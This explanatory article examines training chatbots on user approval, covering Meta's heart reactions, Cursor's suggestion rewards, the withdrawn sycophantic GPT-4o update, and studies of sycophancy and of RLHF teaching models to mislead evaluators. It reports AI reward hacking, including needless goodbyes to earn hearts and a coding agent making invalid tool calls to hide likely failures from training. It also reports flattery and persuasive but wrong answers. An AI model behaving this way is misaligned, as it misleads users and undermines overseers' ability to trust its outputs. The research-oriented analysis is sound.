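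Han and colleagues tested that ability on a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. They kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad to imitate single reactions. A classifier trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a standard reward model. This is encouraging, but each label still came from a person comparing two answers, whereas a heart may depend more on the user's mood. Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's social chatbots, found that classifiers of this kind relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

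The researchers also tested the classifier on ten versions of Meta AI that had already been through live trials. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers compared its average classifier score with the change in its rate of heart reactions in the live trial. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is strong even at the lower end. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that would earn fewer hearts.

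None of those ten models had been trained to raise the classifier's score. Once a policy trains against a score, the relationship can break down, as it did when Gao and colleagues optimised policies too far against a proxy reward model. The classifier was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some appropriate refusals because users seldom leave hearts on refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped with refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the low scores.

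### Training on the best of four answers

The policy started from Llama 3 70B. Training used three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers and learned to imitate the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty to limit drift. This ran for about 10,000 steps and took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. The method trained online against reward models, without PPO or a value network.

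Picking the best of four answers can quickly spread a rare habit. Suppose that 1% of answers contain a farewell and that a farewell always gets the highest score. A set of four answers then has a 3.9% chance of including a farewell, so a policy that perfectly imitates the winners will include one in 3.9% of its answers. After a second round, the figure is 14.9%. In practice the growth is slower, because farewells do not always win and the KL penalty and the other two rewards counteract the increase.

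Helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version of the model. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a "moderate" version and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one.

### What the live test found

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The heart-reaction figures come from this live test, while the helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of prompts.

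| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart rate compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the larger loss to about 2% without changing the differences. If the differences here are typical of individual prompts, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time (a gap of 0.07) and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time (a gap of 0.25).

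The average classifier score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, somewhat more than the rate of heart reactions rose in live use. Over-optimisation would produce a gap like this, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts were also most common in the training data. The answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. Han and colleagues conclude that the training mainly affected the chatbot's personality. A more cheerful personality may be worth having in a companion, but the overall rate of heart reactions is weak evidence of whether Meta AI got better at answering factual questions.

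### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation they have enjoyed, which is also when the chatbot is likely to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The classifier learned this association, and training then encouraged the chatbot to say goodbye when users were not trying to end the conversation.

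In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the high-scoring answer was that it had been nice chatting and that the user should have a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user was having a bad day, the baseline offered to listen and asked what was on their mind. The higher-scoring answer left out the question and introduced a list of resources.

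The word "bye" can account for very little of the 28% gain. The share of messages containing it was only about 2.1 percentage points higher in the aggressive version than in the baseline. Even if those extra messages had earned hearts at twice the average rate, the overall rate would have risen by only about 2%. The more positive tone probably contributed much more.

A chatbot could also raise the share of messages that receive a heart by ending conversations early, even if users gave no more hearts. Suppose each satisfied user leaves one heart at the end of a ten-message conversation. If the chatbot ends the conversation after eight messages instead, the share rises from 10% to 12.5%. Han and colleagues measured hearts per prompt but did not report hearts per user or conversation length, so the size of this effect is unknown.

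They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then be rewarded when the user was leaving, but not when it was pointless. In their test, each reward model had its own prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score the answers that the heart model scored.

### How certain the gains are

With a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts. The moderate version's gain of 9.7% corresponds to 97 more. Han and colleagues calculated the standard error of the difference between the two rates, treating every prompt as independent. With $p_t$ for the moderate version's rate, $p_c$ for the baseline's and $N$ for the number of prompts in each group, it is

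$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{N}+\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.001097 \times 0.998903 + 0.001 \times 0.999}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0000458$$

The standard error is about 46 hearts per million prompts. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 7 to 187 extra hearts, or a gain of 0.7% to 18.7%. The p-value is 0.034, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The aggressive version's gain of 280 hearts is much clearer, with an interval of 18.7% to 37.4% and a p-value of about 0.000000004.

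A million prompts per group was a small sample for detecting the moderate version's gain. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means that a real effect of the expected size would produce a significant result in 80% of repeated tests. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of observations each group needs. With $\bar{p}$ for the average of the two rates, and using the unrounded gain of 9.73%, it gives

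$$n = \frac{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})(1.96+0.84)^2}{(p_t-p_c)^2} \approx \frac{2 \times 0.0010487 \times 0.99895 \times 7.85}{0.0000973^2} \approx 1.74 \text{ million}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. With exactly a million prompts per group, the power was about 56%. In a test of that size, a gain is significant only if the measured value is above roughly 9%. If the true gain were 5%, every significant positive result would be an overestimate, so the 9.7% figure may well be too high. The 28% gain needed only about 230,000 prompts per group for 80% power.

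These numbers are so large because hearts are rare. If users approved of half of all answers, detecting the same relative gain of 9.73% would take only about 1,650 answers per group.

These calculations also assume that each prompt provides independent evidence. Meta assigned users to versions, and one user may send many prompts. Some people leave hearts often and most never do, so 20 prompts from one person reveal less about the chatbot than single prompts from 20 people. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, discuss the same problem in Microsoft's tests, which often assign users to groups but count pages. If every user sends $m$ prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same user, the variance is larger than the independent formula gives by a factor of

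$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each user sent 20 prompts and $\rho$ was only 0.02, the variance would be 1.38 times as large, and the p-value for the moderate version would rise from 0.034 to about 0.07. The sample needed for 80% power would grow from 1.74 million to 2.4 million prompts per group. A 17% increase in variance would make the moderate version's gain non-significant, while the aggressive version's would remain significant after a nearly ninefold increase.

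The correlation in Meta's data is unknown, but it can matter a great deal. Zhou and colleagues at Apple describe a test that would take one week by the standard formula but needed four once they accounted for repeated observations from the same users. In one of their simulations, ignoring the correlation when choosing the sample size raised the false positive rate from the intended 5% to 11.4%, though reaching the same sample size a different way left it at 5.1%.

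The remedy is to measure variation between users. Let $S_i$ be the number of hearts from user $i$, $N_i$ the number of prompts they sent, $\mu_N$ the average number of prompts per user, and $k$ the number of users. The overall heart rate $p$ is total hearts divided by total prompts, and its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S_i - pN_i)}{k\,\mu_N^2}$$

The quantity $S_i - pN_i$ is how many more hearts a user left than we would expect from the number of prompts they sent. A few very enthusiastic users make it vary more, which widens the confidence interval. This formula also allows for users who send very different numbers of prompts. Nie and colleagues used per-user totals to calculate the uncertainty in live tests of Meta's social chatbots.

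### How Meta's social chatbots used reactions

Nie and colleagues concluded that models trained to predict user reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards in online reinforcement learning. They found an "ending bias" in thumbs-up data, similar to the one in Meta AI's heart data, because users tended to react at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. They likened it to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT, which was also trained partly on thumbs-up data. Users also often ignored clarifying questions and gave the thumbs-up to the final answer, which trained the classifier to score long answers above questions.

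For its social chatbots, Meta kept predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation. It used these only as additional scores when selecting answers for the model to imitate.

The main reward, based on trained annotators' comparisons, could also mislead. Meta's reward model scored version 12 of the social chatbot above its predecessor on 70.7% of users' prompts, but on only 43.7% of internal testers' prompts. In a live test, activity per engaged user fell by 2.9%. The developers blamed over-optimisation and decided to keep this kind of win rate below 65%. There is little evidence for that exact limit, because version 14 reached 68.1% on users' prompts and increased activity per engaged user by 11.2%. Version 14 also reached 57.3% on internal prompts, so the gap between the two win rates may have been the better warning about version 12.

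### Cursor's acceptance threshold

Cursor's Tab feature, which suggests code edits, has far more approval data to learn from. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject each suggestion it shows. Cursor can therefore use their reactions directly as rewards, without a classifier to predict them. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the new Tab model, released that September, makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate, the same figures that Jackson and colleagues give on Cursor's own site.

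In Cursor's illustrative example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, so a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. In general, if the reward is $a$ for an accepted suggestion, $-b$ for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would raise it to 40%, and the model would show fewer suggestions. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

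Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and add a filter. According to Jackson and colleagues, the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's developers preferred to train the Tab model itself, because it already had a detailed representation of the code.

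Either approach can raise the acceptance rate without improving any suggestion. Suppose a model shows 100 suggestions and users accept 30. If it withholds 21 that users would have rejected, they accept 30 of 79, and the rate rises from 30% to 38%, a relative increase of about 27%. Withholding 21% of suggestions can't produce a larger relative increase, whatever the starting rate. Cursor reported an increase of 28%. If the two models faced similar coding situations, at least a small part of that gain must have come from better suggestions. The part was probably larger, because no model can predict perfectly which suggestions users will reject.

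Meta AI had to answer every message, so it could not raise its rate of heart reactions by staying silent, though it could shorten conversations. Fewer interruptions suit programmers, but chatbot users rarely want conversations to end early.

During training, Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned another form of reward hacking besides asking questions to avoid risky edits. The developers at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which removed those failures from the training data. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid requests as negative examples.

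For Composer, they also reported measures of what users did later. In a live comparison, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. GitHub reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for its newer Copilot model and a 20% increase in accepted characters that stay in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning learned to write longer suggestions with too many comments, so the developers added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

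## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Like Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions, the model had learned partly from users' reactions. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the effect of those reactions is hard to isolate.

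OpenAI explained the update briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at greater length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

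The withdrawn version complimented users and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

### The reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory of users' earlier conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

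Changes that seem harmless separately can do damage together. In a made-up example, the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the total reward 0.4 points towards flattery. One change leaves the candid answer 0.6 points ahead, but all three put it 0.2 points behind. Under the KL-penalised objective with β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the candid answer by about 403 with one change, but divides them by about 7 with all three.

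OpenAI did not name its optimiser or explain how it turned clicks into a reward. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that the company trained a reward model to predict single reactions, and that the policy over-optimised it. Such a reward model would resemble Meta's heart classifier.

Other user signals besides thumbs ratings were probably involved. In the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But GPT-4o was popular, so engineers kept using the signals in later updates, despite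 warnings from some colleagues that overuse could make the model unsafe. If this is right, the thumbs reward may have added to an existing pressure to give answers that users liked.

OpenAI was more certain about some parts of its explanation than others.

| Claim | How OpenAI put it |
|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic | As a fact |
| The update added a reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data | As a fact |
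| The changes together weakened the primary reward | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad increase |

OpenAI could have tested the suspected causes by training otherwise identical versions with and without each change. It described no such comparison in either account and gave no figures for how often the old and new versions were sycophantic.

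### Why the checks before release missed it

The update did well on most of OpenAI's usual checks. Results on fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like it. The safety tests that can block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

The live test was a poor safeguard against this fault. OpenAI's live tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward had trained the model to earn thumbs-up. Higher scores could therefore have come from better answers or from more flattery.

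Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

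### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when live tests look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, offer some versions to volunteers first and announce even small updates. In its shorter account, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight, but it did not promise to stop training on users' reactions.

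OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the last version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early live tests, sycophantic answers from the faster model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but a model trained to lower one sycophancy score may improve more on similar scores than on kinds of flattery that the graders miss.

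OpenAI continued to use user signals to shape ChatGPT. GPT-5 included a router to choose which model answered each prompt, and OpenAI kept training it on signals such as how often users preferred a response and when they switched models. After users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, the company made it friendlier, with touches such as "Good question". In its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October 2025 it released another version of its default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for responding to users in distress. That December, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman wanted the company to make "better use of user signals".

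### The case that people's preferences cause sycophancy

OpenAI's suspicion fits the common explanation that models flatter people because people reward them for it. The best-known evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants trained partly on human feedback. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

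To find out what annotators had rewarded, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dialogue data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted people's choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

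In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers who could not look anything up also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was a severe test because the researchers had used a reward model to select each sycophantic answer from 4,096 samples, which made it more convincing than ordinary flattery would be.

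Sharma and colleagues measured how optimising against the reward model affected three kinds of sycophancy: biased feedback on a user's work, answers that shift towards the user's beliefs, and repetition of the user's mistakes. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced the shift towards users' beliefs and the repetition of their mistakes. Reinforcement learning increased biased feedback and the repetition of mistakes. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

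Later work has made the explanation less clear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the evidence mostly observational, because it often fails to separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimiser. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines the Anthropic data and two other sets of human preference data. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

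### Sycophancy at each stage of training

If preference training were the main cause, models should become much more sycophantic during that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO, and SmolLM3 used a related method, APO.

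They used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when a user disputes it. The Perez test measures how often a model sides with a user's stated opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, with 50% as the neutral score. ELEPHANT measures how often a model giving personal advice validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. All scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

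| Benchmark | Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Change in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | −5.4 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | −5.8 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | +2.2 |
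| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | +7.2 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | +4.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | −0.8 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only +0.3 points. Fine-tuning had a far larger effect on personal advice, where it added 27 to 35 points.

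The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of the last stage, because a model with no bias would still score 50% on the Perez test. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3's bias towards the user rose from 34.8 to 42.0 points during preference training, so 83% of it was already present when that stage began. Olmo 3's largest increase on this test came after DPO, when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised its score from 81.8% to 93.5%.

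Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each training example activated it. Fine-tuning and preference examples activated it to a broadly similar degree on average, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. Within the preference pairs, the chosen answers activated it more strongly than the rejected ones in all three models. Because DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, counting examples may understate its influence.

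Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in Olmo 3, reported in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model could answer correctly, then objected with short challenges such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

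The cause was the choice of models used to write the answers. In half of Olmo 3's preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels cut this to 0.6%. Yet the chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%), and only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The trained model had apparently learned a trait of the larger model that no single example showed. KTO and five other methods that contrast good and bad answers had at least as strong an effect as DPO, whereas imitating only the chosen answers produced less than half the increase.

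Such studies disagree partly because of how they measure sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a model switches answers only if the user's suggestion outweighs the model's lead, meaning how much more probable its own answer was, measured on a logarithmic scale. If a suggestion has a weight of 2, a model with a lead of 1 switches and a model with a lead of 3 does not, although the user influenced both equally. Training after the base stage made these leads 2 to 20 times larger, so a model can switch less often without giving the user's opinion any less weight.

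Yao et al. distinguish two behaviours with different origins. Models deferred to a claim in the prompt even before fine-tuning, and already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. The tendency to drop an answer when a user merely objected came mostly from later training, and was present by the end of supervised fine-tuning. DPO then made Tülu 3 less likely to give way, while Olmo 2 became more likely to do so at each stage. Yang et al. and Blank et al. found the same contrast between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 when users disputed factual answers. Preference training can evidently increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the data.

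### Why these studies do not settle the GPT-4o case

The open models' preference data was very different from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI collected from ChatGPT users. A language model judged the answers for Tülu 3 and for half of the Olmo 3 data, and in most of the remaining Olmo 3 pairs the preferred answer was simply the one from the larger of two models. Results from this data are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model learns from the approval of the people it is talking to. Lambert quotes John Schulman, who led the work on PPO, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. ChatGPT users do both when they rate a reply, whereas even the crowd-workers in Sharma and colleagues' study were judging replies to somebody else's misconception.

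None of the three models in Yang and colleagues' study learned from live approval, and all had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Their preference training also used fixed answers, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a policy can discover new ways to earn a thumbs-up. A high score after fine-tuning also doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already been through preference training, and a model that imitates their answers may inherit their sycophancy.

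Another difference is that the studies concern which training stage accounts for most of a finished model's sycophancy, while the GPT-4o incident was a sudden increase between two versions of the same model. A new reward could cause such an increase even if earlier training accounts for most of the total. OpenAI's updates involve new post-training, so the cause probably lay there, but post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. Separating their effects would require training the same model with several weights on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and testing how often each version endorses a user's mistake. Meta varied the weight on hearts in this way, but it mainly measured hearts, helpfulness and safety.

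## Experiments in which people approve of worse answers

OpenAI's account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update gave no figures for how far users' approval had diverged from the quality of the answers. Other researchers have compared approval with quality in experiments and, less precisely, in real conversations. People may approve of a worse answer because they cannot tell that it is worse, because they value something besides accuracy, or because the harm comes after they have rated it. More time and better tools for checking answers would help in the first case, but much less in the other two.

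### When people cannot check the answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's approval of a model's answers with whether those answers were correct, before and after PPO training. The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The second task used APPS, the programming problems on which Xu and colleagues had compared PPO with DPO. A program was correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, about 34 on average.

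Each policy had 7 billion parameters. For the reading questions, the researchers ran PPO twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages, and once with a reward model trained on visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, their evaluators checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

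The evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they earned more for accurate judgements. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

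Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only the problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval rate | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
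| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A developer who saw only the approval rates would conclude that training had worked. The error rates show where the extra approvals came from. Approving a wrong answer adds an error, and approving a correct one removes an error. If $\Delta A$ is the change in the approval rate, $\Delta E$ is the change in the error rate, and correctness stays the same, then

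$$\text{extra approvals of wrong answers} = \frac{\Delta A + \Delta E}{2}, \qquad \text{extra approvals of correct answers} = \frac{\Delta A - \Delta E}{2}$$

For programming, practically the whole rise in approval came from programs that did not work. Evaluators approved about 14.4 more wrong programs per hundred, calculated as (14.3 + 14.4)/2, and the change in approved correct programs was almost exactly zero. With the Chatbot Arena reward, wrong answers account for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators approved 10.8 more wrong answers per hundred and 4.8 fewer correct ones.

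The researchers also trained versions with a reward for correct answers. These versions answered correctly more often, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the model chose the right answer more often but did not learn to argue for it, which left many evaluators unsure. Choosing models by approval alone would have favoured those that had learned to persuade over those that had become more accurate.

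After training with the imperfect rewards, the reading model gave more plausible made-up evidence and supported one choice throughout, whereas the original model sometimes switched sides halfway through. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but had fewer obvious mistakes. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8% but passed every test the evaluator tried.

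The time limit is a better explanation for the errors than carelessness or a taste for flattery. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had three minutes. Even before PPO, they were wrong over 40% of the time on a question with two options. Carelessness does not explain the errors, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Flattery does not explain them either, because evaluators were judging correctness and had a financial reason to get it right. The effect might be much smaller with patient experts, although many people who rate chatbots spend less than three minutes on an answer.

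### How much of the effect came from the set-up

The strongest criticism concerns the information the models received during training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories in the reading task to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all. Under these conditions, a policy has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

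They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer model, Llama 3.1, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they took the full stories away again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so seeing the story accounts for most of the improvement. Even then, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the older model or its prompt must also have contributed to it.

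Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information by design, because human judges often cannot consult everything either. But they did not mention this in their paper, and the limit weakens their claim that the effect arises from standard practice. The human results still show that approval can rise without any gain in correctness, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in a well-built pipeline.

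Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their improved model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody measured whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. The programming result has different weaknesses. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input limit, and a cap of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code. The reward also trained the model to pass simple tests, which the evaluators used. With only ten evaluators, the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

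Both policies came from small models that are now about three years old. The retest with Llama 3.1 suggests that a stronger model can earn more reward by solving problems honestly, but it may also write more convincing arguments for its wrong answers. Neither experiment measures which effect would be larger. DPO shares this problem with PPO, because if people prefer a convincing wrong answer to a plain correct one, it will learn from the same mistaken pair.

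### When people value something besides accuracy

In many conversations, users aren't trying to judge whether an answer is correct. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The objective persona was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The mildly sycophantic one avoided direct criticism, and the strongly sycophantic one agreed with users even when they were wrong. The baseline had no special instructions.

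They first tested the personas on MMLU-Pro, without pressure from a user, and on TruthfulQA, where a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for an alternative. They then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the personas. The last two columns show how much higher people rated each persona than the objective one on five-point scales.

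| Persona | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The personas had about the same knowledge, but differed greatly in whether they stuck to a correct answer. People gave the most reliable persona the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the baseline. These ratings don't show that people preferred false answers, because they never saw the TruthfulQA conversations and only discussed policy questions that have no agreed answer. An inability to check facts is therefore also unlikely to explain the ratings. People seem to have disliked the disagreement or how the model expressed it.

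Neither sycophantic persona got significantly higher satisfaction ratings than the baseline, although the strongly sycophantic one kept far fewer correct answers under pressure. One reason the ratings didn't rise may be that the baseline was already agreeable. It sided with the user 71.7% of the time on the part of the Perez test about language research, where a neutral score is 50%. Its average satisfaction rating was also 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

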